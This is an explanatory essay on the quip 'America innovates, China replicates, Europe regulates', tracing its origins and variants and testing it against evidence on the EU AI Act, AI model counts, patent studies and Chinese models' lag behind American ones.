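# "America innovates, China replicates, Europe regulates": the saying and the argument over AI rules

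## What does the saying claim, and where did it come from?

"America innovates, China replicates, Europe regulates" is a stock joke about technology policy. People use it to mock the European Union's rules for digital business and, since 2023, especially the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. In June 2025, the International Monetary Fund's magazine, *Finance & Development*, presented the saying as critics' summary of Europe's approach to innovation, with the AI Act as "Exhibit A" (IMF, 2025).

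The saying has three two-word clauses whose verbs, in English, end on the same sound. It follows an old type of joke about three nationalities, in which the last one to appear is the fool. *Ci sono un americano, un cinese…* (2024), an article about the AI Act in the Italian newspaper Il Piccolo, takes its title from the opening of such a joke ("There's an American, a Chinese…") and puts "as usual" before Europe's verb. China comes off badly too, since "replicates" is a polite word for copying. The punchline is that Europe, unlike China, ends up with nothing to sell.

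Read literally, the saying makes three claims: new technology starts in the United States, Chinese firms copy it, and Europeans write rules for it. Anyone can check each claim separately, and some could be true and others false. Hardly anyone repeats the saying just to make these claims, though. Listeners take it to mean that Europe lags *because* it regulates, which the saying doesn't state.

The saying doesn't state a cause, and its descriptions would fit several explanations. A region with few large technology companies of its own has less to lose by regulating them, so Europe's lag could have led to its rules. Or a shortage of investment could hold European firms back whatever the rules. It is easy to read a cause into these descriptions. The IMF article puts the AI Act next to the remark that Europe has yet to produce a major player in AI, then adds that productivity at US technology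 firms has risen by nearly 40 percent since 2005 while European firms have stagnated. All of that may be true, but a law in force since August 2024 can't explain a gap that has been growing since 2005. Older EU rules might, but that is a different claim and needs its own evidence.

Some people who use the saying have another complaint, that regulation hurts Europeans as buyers of technology. Dans (2024), in *Estados Unidos inventa, China copia… y Europa regula*, complains that foreign companies used to launch in Europe and pay the fines, but now increasingly launch everywhere else and leave Europe with older versions. Dans, a professor of innovation at IE University in Spain, gives two examples. Tesla's Full Self-Driving system makes European drivers put force on the wheel every few minutes, and Apple was about to withhold the AI features of its new iPhone software from the European market.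 If he is right, regulation hurts European customers, but it doesn't follow that it stops a European company from building an AI model.

### The AI Act

The European Commission, the EU's executive arm, proposed the AI Act in 2021, and it has been in force since August 2024. It places stricter duties on riskier uses and models. Nagrath (2026), in *The EU AI Act’s Costs to American Innovation*, published by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank critical of the law, explains that the Act bans systems with "unacceptable" risk, such as social scoring (rating people on their conduct), puts its strictest requirements on high-risk systems, and places few requirements on the rest. High-risk uses, according to Il Piccolo, include deciding on a loan or a benefit, screening job applications and managing staff, and organisations that use AI for them must have rules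 to counter bias in the data. Makers of general-purpose AI models, which can be used for many tasks and include those behind chatbots, have separate duties. The Act binds any provider in the world whose models or systems reach users in the EU. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine their makers up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month in *The EU can now inspect AI models*. The Commission had already proposed loosening the law in November 2025 through the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to simplify and delay parts of EU digital law, including the AI Act.

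So "regulates" covers quite different things. A bank that buys software to judge loan applications falls under the Act even if it has built no AI. The rules for general-purpose models bear directly on the race the joke is about, and the leading suppliers of those models to the EU are American, as Nagrath complains. A European start-up that sells hiring software must follow the high-risk rules. The saying doesn't show whether those duties are heavy enough to decide who builds what, which is still an open question.

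### The wordings

The verb for China varies most between versions of the saying. It can be "replicates", "copies", "imitates" or sometimes a much kinder word. America either "innovates" or "invents", which makes little difference, and Europe almost always "regulates".

The saying was soon translated. On 4 June 2024 Il Piccolo printed an Italian version, in which the Chinese "copy", and described it as a remark many people had made about the AI Act. Three weeks later Dans used a Spanish version as a headline in the newspaper El Español. The verbs still sound somewhat alike in both languages (*innovano, copiano, regolano* in Italian), which may help explain why the joke works in translation. Dans only partly agrees with his own headline. He opens by saying that relatively little is left of the old idea that China copies what America invents, but that Europe's part hasn't changed.

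Others have changed the clause about China. Soon after the Chinese start-up DeepSeek released a language model that rivalled American ones in some respects, Birchard (2025) wrote that the United States innovates, "China innovates some more, and Europe regulates". The line appeared in *How EU wants to change AI, big tech image amid US pressure*, a report from Brussels that Germany's international broadcaster Deutsche Welle published on 11 February 2025. The Catalan newspaper Ara (2026) gives a version in which China manufactures and mentions another in which it copies. A shorter, related saying, "U.S. invents, China scales", leaves out Europe. Ganglani (2026), in *'U.S. invents, China scales' no longer explains the tech race*, reports that at a conference in Macau on 2 December 2026 the innovation writer Mehran Gul rejected this saying as unfair to Chinese invention.

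These changes make the joke a poor guide to what its tellers think of China. People who say China "copies" disagree with people who say it "innovates some more", but both end with the same line about Europe. Most of them mention China to set up that line.

A few people reorder the saying. Sports Tech Group's *If America Invents, China Replicates and Europe Regulates* tests it against a shortlist of sports technology start-ups and concludes that "Europe innovates, America elevates". It argues that many of the industry's most inventive ideas come from Europe and Israel and take off once an American sport adopts them. This is one person's experience of one industry, and it leaves out China. Some critics of EU policy use a gloomier version, in which Europe innovates, the United States scales up the invention and sets the terms of business, and Europe then regulates, harming its own firms. This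 version does make a causal claim, but it doesn't support blaming rules for Europe's lag, because Europe has already lost the market by the time it regulates. Regulation could still make that loss harder to reverse, even if it didn't cause it.

The saying has also spread beyond AI. In her 2025 article *America Innovates, China Replicates, Europe Regulates*, Kolm uses the standard wording to discuss small and medium-sized firms, and she blames bureaucracy in general. Some of the problems she lists, such as access to raw materials and disrupted logistics, have no obvious connection to technology rules.

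### Who said it first

The origin of the saying seems to be unknown. *Beyond Overinvestment in Large Language Models*, an article from the Italian think tank Vision, gives the wording as "invents, copies, regulates" and says that it has circulated for years within American universities and that its origin remains unclear. Sports Tech Group calls it an old saying that is "doing the rounds again". Neither source gives an early example. The Vision article is undated, but it discusses Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness, so its claim about American universities is a recollection from after the joke had become common. The claim is plausible, but no document supports it.

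A firm date is available for the beginning of 2024. A blog post of 2 February that year, *America innovates, China replicates, Europe regulates* (2024), reproduces the opening of a column by Greg Ip of The Wall Street Journal under the headline "Europe Regulates Its Way to Last Place". Ip begins with Europe's narrow escape from recession and its losses to the United States in AI and to China in electric vehicles, then names regulation as the one field where the EU still leads. The saying comes next, in quotation marks, and Ip remarks that it has never "so aptly captured each region's comparative advantage". (Comparative advantage is the economist's term for whatever a country does best relative to the other things it could do.)

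Two details in that passage suggest that Ip didn't invent the saying. Ip puts it in quotation marks without explaining it, which writers don't normally do with a new phrase of their own, and "never before" makes sense only if people were already applying the saying. Ip is better described as someone who brought it to a large readership. The blogger used the saying, not Ip's headline, as the title of the post, which is a small sign that readers remembered it. Ip's example fits "China replicates" badly, because a China that beats Europe in electric cars is doing more than replicating.

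The saying may have begun as a quip about America and China, with a rhyming line about Europe added later. When Dans describes the "old aphorism", he mentions only American innovation and Chinese copying, then brings in Europe as his own subject. "U.S. invents, China scales" also names only those two countries. The later addition is a guess, and Dans may simply have shortened the saying to introduce his article.

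### The joke as a picture

The saying also has a visual version on social media. Paolanti (2025), in *Anatomy of a Meme*, describes an image he saw during the negotiations over American tariffs on the EU. Two men are fighting in a bar while a third sits apart with headphones on, reading a book. In the caption, the fighters are China and the United States, struggling for supremacy in AI, and the reader is the EU, busy with yet another document on the subject. Paolanti doesn't mention who made the image or when, so it doesn't help date the saying.

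In this joke, China is an equal in the brawl rather than a copyist, and Europe looks worse than it does in the saying. A regulator at least makes other people change what they do, but the man with the headphones has no effect on the fight. That picture is hard to reconcile with the complaint that the AI Act burdens American companies, since critics can't very well say that the same law does too much and does nothing.

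Paolanti, a doctoral candidate in comparative constitutional law at the University of Siena, treats memes as a rough measure of public opinion and looks for the grain of truth in this one. He thinks the reader in the meme only appears idle. Europe has companies, including Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha and DeepL in Germany. It also has a programme of rules, most recently a code of practice that accompanies the AI Act's duties for makers of general-purpose models. The code is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign it, which he admits may make the EU look hesitant. His main argument is for patience, because the European approach puts people's safety and rights above the market and he expects it to succeed through the Brussels effect. This is the legal scholar Anu Bradford's name for the spread of EU rules abroad, as firms apply them worldwide or other states copy them. Until then, he writes,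 the EU should accept "temporary sacrifices".

He says the German companies work on accessory applications and don't develop general-purpose AI. He also grants that the European approach is at a structural disadvantage in a race for rapid progress with little regard for rights, because it takes more time, energy and money. So he accepts much of the joke's causal claim and argues that the European approach is worth the disadvantage. He briefly mentions a possible second cause, which is that the EU has neither invested public money on China's scale nor left private capital as free as the United States has. If the missing investment matters more than the rules, Europe could drop the rules and still fall behind.

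Other jokes replace the book with a bottle cap. America shows off a new AI model, China shows off another, and the EU presents a plastic cap that stays attached to its bottle. The EU's directive on single-use plastics has required such caps on plastic bottles under three litres since 3 July 2024. They are an easy target because many European shoppers have struggled with one. The jokes leave out the rule's environmental purpose.

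At least one defender of regulation willingly accepts the comparison. In *From bottle caps to the AI Act*, an inno3 opinion piece, Benjamin Jean argues that the bottle-cap rule redirected innovation without stifling it, by making manufacturers solve an engineering problem they would otherwise have ignored. Jean expects the AI Act to work similarly and to benefit users well outside Europe, since a separate production line for the European market often costs more than applying the European standard everywhere. The argument is reasonable for caps, but it is still a forecast for AI, since the piece has no example of a developer that built something better because the Act required it.

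## Who repeats the saying, and what do they use it to argue?

The fullest argument for the saying is still Greg Ip's Wall Street Journal column, "Europe Regulates Its Way to Last Place". Ip mentions a conversation in Davos "earlier this month", so he wrote the column in January 2024. The Greek newspaper To Vima reprinted it in full.

### Greg Ip's column

Ip thinks EU officials still believe in free trade, unlike the Americans or the Chinese, and that much of their regulation protects consumers and competition from meddling national governments. But he argues that protecting consumers can reduce profits, that the hope of profit drives investment and innovation, and that the EU "might be getting that trade-off wrong".

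His main example is mobile phones. European regulators have resisted mergers that would leave only a handful of carriers in each market. As a result, according to the telecoms consultant John Strand, Europe has 43 groups running 102 operators for 474 million people, while the United States has three major networks for 335 million. Europeans pay about a third of what Americans do, but European carriers invest only half as much per customer. Strand estimates that bringing their networks up to the American standard would cost about $300 billion. The Swedish network equipment maker Ericsson also loses sales in Europe because many carriers are too small and unprofitable to upgrade.

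There is probably a trade-off, but the number of operators makes the effect of merger policy look larger than it is. Most of the contrast with America comes from national borders. Mobile markets in Europe are largely national, and 102 operators across at least 27 countries is fewer than four per country. If regulators had let every EU country go down to three, there would still be about 80.

Ip concedes that Europe's economy underperforms for many reasons, including demographics and energy costs, and that American regulators also intervene. But he says they tend to wait for evidence of harm, while European regulators will act on the mere possibility of it, an approach known as the precautionary principle. Ip thinks this approach can "throttle innovation in its cradle", and cites a study in which European venture capital fell relative to American after the EU began applying its privacy law,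 the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in 2018. The mobile phone example doesn't support this argument, because blocking a merger to keep prices low is ordinary competition policy, which America has too.

Ip fears the same will happen with AI. European AI companies had raised $44 billion in venture capital since 2021, about as much as Chinese companies and a quarter as much as American ones. European industry had warned lawmakers that the AI Act could drive companies and investors away. Negotiators watered down the draft, and days later the French AI company Mistral closed a funding round that valued it at about $2 billion. Ip leaves readers to infer a link between the last two events, but investors rarely settle a deal of that size in a few days. The venture capital figures also predate the AI Act's entry into force, so at most they show investors reacting to a law they expected.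 They also put Europe about level with China, which the saying doesn't suggest.

Towards the end Ip moves away from technology rules. A European-born founder of an American company tells him that no single cause explains Europe's lack of winners, but puts "regulatory culture" near the top of the list. The founder cites tax and labour laws that make it hard to grant stock options or dismiss staff. Ip also quotes the consultancy McKinsey on public money. China spends 2 to 5 percent of its GDP on industrial policy and Europe 1 percent. In December 2023 Brussels approved up to $1.3 billion of aid for cloud computing research over eight years, which is 4 percent of what Amazon's cloud division invests in a single year. Ip concludes that Europe must rethink the balance between regulation and innovation, although these figures alone would suggest that it should spend more.

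Ip (2025) returned to the subject a year later in *The Darkening Skies Over Europe's Economy*. He writes that the EU's priorities moved "from prosperity toward protection" of privacy, data and the climate, and that Europeans who pushed hard to rein in big tech companies now lament having none of their own. He notes that seven American stocks are worth more than the stock markets of seven European countries combined. Two of those countries, Britain and Switzerland, are outside the EU, so EU law can't fully explain the gap.

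### Conferences and boardrooms

Kristof (2024) reports hearing variants of the saying "again and again" at the Trilateral Commission's meeting in Brussels in the summer of 2024. The Commission is a private forum for politicians, executives and academics from North America, Europe and Asia. His New York Times column, *Is Europe a model for America?*, which the San Juan Daily Star reprinted on 30 August, gives a version that leaves out China and says only that America innovates and Europe regulates.

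Kristof, a liberal who has often looked to Europe for lessons, still sees a case for regulation because he believes Europe has protected people better from monopolies and toxic chemicals. But he fears that "overregulation and weak governance" may undermine Europe's future. Much of his evidence concerns things other than regulation, such as an ageing population and an EU budget that puts almost a quarter of its money into farming and rural areas while America invests in computer chips. His hopeful examples are Sweden, the home of Spotify, and Estonia, which he calls one of the world's most high-tech countries, though both are in the EU and subject to its rules.

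Others soon made the point more bluntly. *America innovates while Europe regulates*, a 2024 post on an economics blog, presents Kristof's column as a reluctant admission by the newspaper. The blogger uses Kristof's growth rates for 2023, 2.5 percent in America and 0.4 percent in the EU, to calculate that American income will double in 29 years and European income in 180. The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that Europe will keep growing at the rate of one bad year for almost two centuries.

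Business leaders who make the same argument often have a stake in it. In *America and Europe have taken different routes on trying to 'control AI'*, Cassidy (2026) quotes two Ericsson executives. Erik Ekudden, the chief technology officer, says that "you can't lead with regulation". Per Narvinger, the head of networks, says America has three main operators, while he loses count of Europe's. Ip used the same example two years earlier and had also interviewed Ericsson's chief executive. The company may well be right about European networks, but it would also gain if its customers merged and had more to spend on equipment.

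Asha Jadeja, a Silicon Valley investor, rewords the saying in an op-ed that the FII Institute (2026), a Saudi-based foundation, published in June. She writes that America produced Google and Amazon, China produced Alibaba and Tencent, and "Europe produced regulations". She argues that Europe treats new technology as a threat, so capital, start-ups and talent leave, but she gives no figures. Google DeepMind, which she lists among the American leaders in AI, began in London. Her own story also has little to do with rules and seems to be a better argument for universities and early investors. She and her husband left India for Stanford University, where they mentored Sergey Brin as he was building what became Google.

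### Free-market critics in Europe

Many critics of EU rules are European. Kolm, the Austrian economist who used the saying as her title, argues that Europe has plenty of capital but drives it away. More than €300 billion of household savings leaves the EU every year, which she blames partly on regulation, taxes and fragmented financial markets. She therefore rejects the main remedy in Mario Draghi's report, around €800 billion of extra investment a year, and wants governments to cut taxes and rules instead.

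She makes an exception for trade, where she would have the EU consider "targeted trade tools" against artificially cheap imports. These tools are also a form of regulation, but they are aimed at foreigners. She doesn't really believe the second clause of her title either. In her account, China had moved from imitation to adaptation by the 2000s and then began to innovate itself, although its companies still often replicate when they bring products to market.

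Brussels Signal's *Regulate, never innovate*, an opinion piece from June 2025, echoes the saying in its headline but never quotes it. The author accuses a risk-averse political class of stifling innovation with GDPR and the AI Act, and compares Europe with China in the last decades of the Qing dynasty. The author accepts that AI is highly dangerous and that companies must develop it responsibly, but objects that Europe restrains its own companies while its competitors, who are well ahead, restrain nobody. This is a more serious argument than the saying, because a rule that is sensible for everyone can still hurt whoever adopts it alone. The argument is weaker against the AI Act, though, because American and Chinese companies must also follow the Act when they sell in Europe.

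Most of the figures in the piece are about money. America invests $120 billion a year in AI and Europe invested €22 billion in 2024, while Chinese government funds put $912 billion into AI and other technology firms over a decade. The Chinese figure covers more years and more industries than the others, so the three don't compare well. They also fit oddly with Kolm's article, because she wants the state to step back and the largest figure Brussels Signal gives is for Chinese government spending.

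In September 2026 Thomas Jarzombek, a state secretary for digital affairs in the German government, too warned that Europe was concentrating too much on regulation and falling behind America and China in AI, according to the Rhein-Zeitung's *Staatssekretär* (2026). He called on companies to invest more in AI data centres.

### American commentators and officials

In the United States the same argument often serves to defend American companies. Hot Air's *Kristof*, a conservative blog's August 2024 response to the column, adds the clause about China that the column left out, saying that China "does replicate" American inventions as fast as it can copy or steal them. The blogger worries that the EU slows America down while having no say over China, and concludes that Americans shouldn't give Europe much control over their industries. Kristof wanted Europe to change its rules for its own sake,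 while the blogger mostly wants Europe's rules to leave Americans alone.

Two pieces from September 2026 divide in a similar way. In *Europe Has No Frontier AI Industry*, published on the conservative site Townhall, Bolt (2026) mocks Europe for leading in rules without a frontier industry, and also criticises its strict data centre rules. A day earlier, Nagrath had argued that the AI Act endangers American innovation, because compliance costs and possible fines might discourage Americans from investing in AI and shrink their country's lead over China.

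American officials have made both arguments, though none of them appears to have used the saying. Vice President JD Vance told the AI Action Summit in Paris on 11 February 2025 that America "cannot and will not accept" foreign governments "tightening the screws" on its technology companies. He also attacked the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online content, and said the United States leads the world in AI and plans to stay ahead. The United States then declined to sign the summit's declaration on "inclusive" and "ethical" AI, which 60 countries, including China, supported. Birchard's report on the summit opens with a variant of the saying, but the wording is hers, not Vance's.

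Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, went further in January 2026, telling NBC News before the World Economic Forum in Davos that burdensome rules like the AI Act are "an absolute disaster" and that decades of an "A-B test" have made the recipe for technological leadership obvious. In an A/B test, a company randomly assigns users to two versions of a product that differ only in the feature being tested. America and Europe also differ in capital markets, energy prices, languages and much else, so comparing their histories can't isolate the effect of regulation, though Kratsios may still be right about the AI Act.

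### People who quote it to disagree

The German Marshall Fund (GMF), a transatlantic policy organisation, took three American state lawmakers to Paris and Brussels in December 2025. GMF's account of the trip, *Beyond "US Innovates, Europe Regulates"*, treats the two-part version of the saying as a stereotype that hides what the two sides have in common. The lawmakers, a Republican from Utah and Democrats from Virginia and Massachusetts, were keen on new AI rules at home and in Europe, and were surprised that many EU officials wanted to simplify the EU's rules. All three specialise in technology policy, so their enthusiasm is weak evidence of what American politicians in general think. But Americans do regulate AI. As the lawmakers left for Europe, the White House was about to issue an order meant to override some state AI laws.

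Others attack the argument without relying on the saying's wording. Budd (2026) finds GDPR annoying but doubts that it explains Silicon Valley. He thinks critics of regulation imagine that companies built freely until governments interfered, even though markets depend on contracts, courts and bankruptcy law. He finds it more useful to ask whom the rules serve.

In *The EU's AI Power Play*, a paper for the think tank Carnegie Europe, Csernatoni (2025) reports that some European experts see the claim that rules stifle innovation as largely constructed by American actors for strategic reasons. She herself calls such narratives "often imported from across the Atlantic". This explanation fits Vance, who was openly defending American companies, but not Kolm, Jarzombek or Ericsson, who have European reasons for the same complaint. Csernatoni also thinks that Europe's reputation for strict rules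 deters founders and investors whether or not Europe deserves it. If so, people who repeat the saying may add slightly to the problem they complain about, though this would be very hard to measure.

By the second half of 2026, some commentators were judging the AI Act separately from the question of why Europe lags. Constantin (2026), in *Nick Clegg says AI labs can't keep marking their own homework*, reports that Clegg, the former British deputy prime minister and Meta executive, called the Act a "dog's dinner", built before ChatGPT, but blamed Europe's trouble on capital and a fragmented market. Toma (2026), in *You Can't Regulate Your Way to AI Sovereignty*, recalls the mockery of the Act and suggests that legal stability now looks valuable because American politics has disrupted companies like Anthropic. Toma still doubts that regulation can make up for America's computing power.

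### The EU's change of tone

Birchard noticed that Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, mentioned "rules" and "regulations" only once at the Paris summit where Vance spoke. She talked instead about raising €200 billion for AI, building "gigafactories" (very large computing centres) and cutting red tape. Carla Hustedt of the Mercator Foundation, a German think tank, told Birchard she feared this shift in emphasis would lead the EU to neglect the good laws it already had.

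The EU changed its policies as well as its tone. By May 2025, Csernatoni writes, it had shelved a planned directive on liability for harm caused by AI, and its new codes of practice were more supportive than restrictive. The EU had begun softening its approach before the AI Act passed, when a group of governments led by France secured an exemption for national security. She attributes the shift to industry lobbying, competition with America and China, and Draghi's call for simpler rules. Nothing suggests that the saying influenced any of these decisions.

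The Digital Omnibus followed in November 2025, as part of an agenda to "radically lighten the regulatory load". According to GMF, civil society groups called this a reversal that weakens people's rights. GMF notes that it also creates uncertainty, which is bad for business. Von der Leyen has insisted that "we set our own standards, we set our own regulations".

The Commission can't amend the AI Act through the Omnibus unless the European Parliament and the member states' governments agree. Some of the Act's deadlines have since been postponed, as EconoTimes' *Tyler Cowen Says AI Rules May Overreach* (2026) reported on 22 October, but that doesn't mean the whole package has become law. The EU is also still regulating AI, and the Commission has been able to fine the makers of general-purpose models since August 2026. By October, according to eNCA's *US, China, EU* (2026), calls to rein in the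 most powerful AI systems were growing worldwide.

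## Are its three descriptions accurate?

### America innovates

In *Perchè l'Europa deve investire sull'AI*, a speech at Milan's Polytechnic on 1 December 2025, Mario Draghi said that the United States had produced 40 large foundation models in the previous year, China 15 and the EU three. Foundation models are AI models that developers can adapt to many purposes.

Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) had published the same three numbers that spring, but its *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) gives them for "notable AI models" rather than large foundation models, and for Europe rather than the EU. Counting Europe instead of the EU makes no difference for 2024, because all three European models were French, according to Bett (2025), in *Number of notable AI models by select geographic areas 2024*. Counting notable models instead of large ones matters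 more, because the research group Epoch AI picks the notable models by hand, for reasons such as record performance, historical importance or a high number of citations, so the list can include a small specialised model and leave out a large one.

A count like this also gives a minor model the same weight as one that changed the field, and leaves out chips, software and everything else people build around models. Models are also hard to assign to countries. Epoch AI assigns a model to a country if at least one of its authors works at an institution there, and the tally by company counts Google DeepMind's work under Google, though the lab began in London.

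The American lead is still too large for these problems to explain. For 2025, Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) lists 50 American models, 30 Chinese and two European, one from France and one from Britain. OpenAI alone released 19, and the Chinese company Alibaba released 11. South Korea, which the saying doesn't mention, had five.

The rise from 40 to 50 doesn't mean that American output grew. Epoch AI keeps adding older models to its database, and by its current figures every major region released fewer models in 2025 than in 2024. The 2025 figures have changed too, and Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), the web version of the same chapter, now lists 59 American models and 35 Chinese. On either count, America had about 1.7 models for each Chinese one in 2025, compared with 2.7 in the count Draghi used. China may well be catching up, but revisions to the 2024 figures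 could account for part of the change.

Other measures give a different order. These are all from Stanford HAI, and "Europe" includes Britain:

| Measure | United States | China | Europe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notable AI models, 2025 | 50 | 30 | 2 |
| Share of AI papers, 2024 | 7.3% | 17.8% | 11.1% |
| Share of citations of AI papers, 2024 | 12.6% | 20.6% | 19.5% |
| Share of AI patents granted, 2024 | 12.1% | 74.2% | 3.0% |
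| Share of citations of AI patents, 2010–24 | 51.9% | 29.8% | 4.2% |

The shares of papers are rough, because almost two fifths of the papers have no known country, but America's is smaller than Europe's. America's strength is in the most capable models and the most influential patents. It also still has the most papers among each year's 100 most-cited on AI, but its number fell from 64 in 2021 to 46 in 2024, while China's rose from 33 to 41. "America innovates" is therefore accurate about AI, provided it isn't taken to mean that China and Europe don't innovate.

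### China replicates

Alicia García-Herrero, an economist at the Brussels think tank Bruegel, and her co-authors measured invention and replication separately in *Radical novelties in critical technologies and spillovers* (2025). They used a language model to read patents in AI, semiconductors and quantum computing, filed from 2019 to 2023 at the American and European patent offices or through the international system. They called a patent a "radical novelty" if its invention had not appeared in any earlier patent granted since 1979 but appeared in at least five later ones. They measured replication by how long similar technology took to appear in another region's patents after a radical novelty was published.

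On invention, *Which companies are ahead in frontier innovation on critical technologies?* (García-Herrero, Krystyanczuk and Schindowski, 2025) found the United States slightly ahead of China in AI, with a clear lead in generative AI, and far ahead in quantum computing. China led in more areas of semiconductors, though not in chip design, which earns the most money. The EU came a distant third in AI and chips and was about level with China in quantum computing. In AI, American radical novelties rose from 298 in 2019 to 571 in 2023, while the EU's rose from 70 to 90, so America went from about four times the EU's number to about six times.

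China does more than replicate in AI, and its strengths are mostly in machines that see and move. Bruegel's *What can Europe learn from China's critical-tech innovation push?* (2025) credits China with over 40 percent of the three economies' breakthroughs in computer vision for surveillance and autonomous systems, and 55 percent of those in AI for drones and other aircraft.

China does replicate very quickly, though. Similar AI patents appear there about six months after an American or European breakthrough. In chips, where American export controls are concentrated, China is about half as fast. The United States also replicates Chinese patents quickly, while the EU takes 18 to 24 months to replicate either country's patents in all three technologies. Ideas spread slowly even between EU countries. Bruegel treats fast replication as a strength, because a country that quickly absorbs foreign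 breakthroughs can partly make up for having few of its own, and by that standard Europe replicates too little.

"Replicate" may also be too strong for what the researchers measured. Patent offices usually publish an application about 18 months after its first filing. If a similar Chinese patent is published six months after an American one, the Chinese inventors probably filed theirs before they could have read the American patent. They may have learned of the idea from a paper or a product, or been working on it at the same time. The six-month figure is better evidence that Chinese and American engineers are both working near the frontier than that one group copies the other.

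García-Herrero and colleagues describe several other limits. They left out patents filed only in China, because subsidies had inflated the numbers there, and they note that some Chinese firms may hide their progress to avoid American sanctions. Both could make China look less inventive than it is. Raw patent counts, however, would make it look more inventive than it is. The Chinese search company Baidu published 11,879 AI patents in five years, of which 0.33 percent were radically novel, while the French firm Stanley Robotics had six radically novel patents out of 63. The method also ignores steady small improvements, however valuable, and the data stop in 2023, before the Chinese models that most challenge the saying.

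In *Radical Novelties in Critical Technologies* (2026), the economist García Herrero argues that China is now producing breakthroughs in foundational fields as well as applying other people's. She expects the old division, in which the West invents and the East manufactures, to collapse if this continues.

Mehran Gul, who rejected "U.S. invents, China scales" in December 2026, thinks it already has. His example, as Ganglani reports, is "Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition", a 2015 paper from Microsoft's research lab in Beijing and one of the most cited in AI. Until then, neural networks became hard to train as they gained layers. The paper added shortcuts that carry a layer's input past it unchanged, so each layer only has to learn a correction, which made it possible to train much deeper networks.

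It is a good example of invention in China, but it is hard to credit to one country because the lab belonged to an American company. It is also 11 years old, so it is weak evidence of how inventive Chinese companies are today. Gul thinks the stereotype persists because perceptions of China "often tend to lag reality by about five years". He also thinks people read too much into company valuations. When he spoke, Anthropic was worth about $1.4 trillion and the Chinese AI company Z.ai about $21 billion. He attributes the gap to American firms' access to the world's capital.

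### How far behind are Chinese models?

The best Chinese models now trail the best American ones by months. For each open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found the first day a publicly available closed model had reached the same score on an index of benchmarks. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 93 days earlier. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on 4 November, and it has grown only because time has passed.

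The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Among models that anyone can download, America therefore trails China by about three months, but that lag doesn't show that Amazon copied Chinese models.

Kimi K3.1 Pro did even better on another index. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that it scored 55 at its launch in October, behind only Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 and ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon, both at 53. It also cost half as much to use as Opus 5.5. Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026) put the lead of Anthropic's best model at only 2.7 percent in March.

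These comparisons may make Chinese labs look better than they are. Raschka notes that American companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private. Developers can also tune a model to benchmarks whose questions are public. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks from around spring 2026, estimates that open models were four to six months behind closed ones on public tests but eight to ten months behind on private tests. Epoch AI puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months. Both estimates cover open-weight models from every country, but they are a fair guide to China's position because the leading open-weight models are Chinese. The newsletter Interconnects describes open models as in "perpetual catch-up", because the best closed models keep making new tasks possible.

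The strongest case for "replicates" concerns distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a more capable model's answers. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to send its Claude models over 16 million prompts, and in June it accused Alibaba of an even larger campaign. A hostile article in the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, reports both accusations (Chen and Zhang, 2026, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*). OpenAI made a similar complaint about Moonshot in September (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*). The same month, American agencies made similar accusations against six Chinese firms.

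China's commerce ministry called the agencies' allegations groundless and said distillation is a common practice that American companies also use, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026). Beijing had already accused American firms in July of training on Chinese models, according to *Beijing Accuses US AI Firms of Training Models on Chinese Examples* (2026), a report carried by the Deccan Chronicle. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) quotes researchers outside government who saw no good evidence that Moonshot had used distillation to build its earlier Kimi K3 model, and some who pointed to the model's own technical innovations.

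Anthropic and OpenAI compete with the companies they accuse, but Anthropic's figures are specific, and it would be surprising if no Chinese lab had distilled American models. It is much harder to know how much distillation helped. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that neither the agencies nor Anthropic measured its role in Chinese AI as a whole. A steady lag of a few months doesn't settle the question, because a lab would trail the Americans whether it copied their models' answers or invented its own methods but had fewer chips. "China follows closely" fits the evidence better than "China replicates".

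### Europe regulates

Europe does regulate AI, but so do America and China. Euronews' *Laws, pledges or an iron grip?* (2026), an October overview, describes their approaches as "sharply different", and the "iron grip" in its title does not refer to Europe.

A company doesn't need the EU's permission to release a general-purpose AI model. It has to meet the AI Act's duties, but the Commission uses the enforcement powers it gained in August 2026 mainly on models already on the market.

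China often requires checks before an AI product reaches the public. Its interim rules on generative AI took effect in August 2023, a year before the AI Act entered into force. A company that offers the Chinese public a chatbot capable of influencing opinion must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm with the authorities. The chatbot's answers must also uphold "core socialist values", a requirement with no counterpart in European law. The rules exempt research that never reaches the public, so a Chinese lab can experiment freely, but releasing a product at home is in this respect harder than in Europe.

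In October 2026 China also proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models and agents, as AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*. The draft exempts technology that developers have already made public through open-source releases or papers. The commerce ministry said one aim was to prevent misuse. Whatever its motive, the government would have little reason to control these exports if it thought Chinese companies only replicated foreign technology.

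American developers face lighter rules, most of them set by the states. Since January 2026, California has required the largest developers of frontier models, the most capable models of their time, to publish a safety plan and report serious incidents, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. For a company with $50 billion in global revenue, the AI Act's 3 percent ceiling would allow a fine of $1.5 billion. New York passed its own law on frontier models in December 2025. The White House issued its order against some state AI laws that month, but an order can't repeal a state law. It can only direct federal agencies to challenge the law in court or put pressure on the state in other ways.

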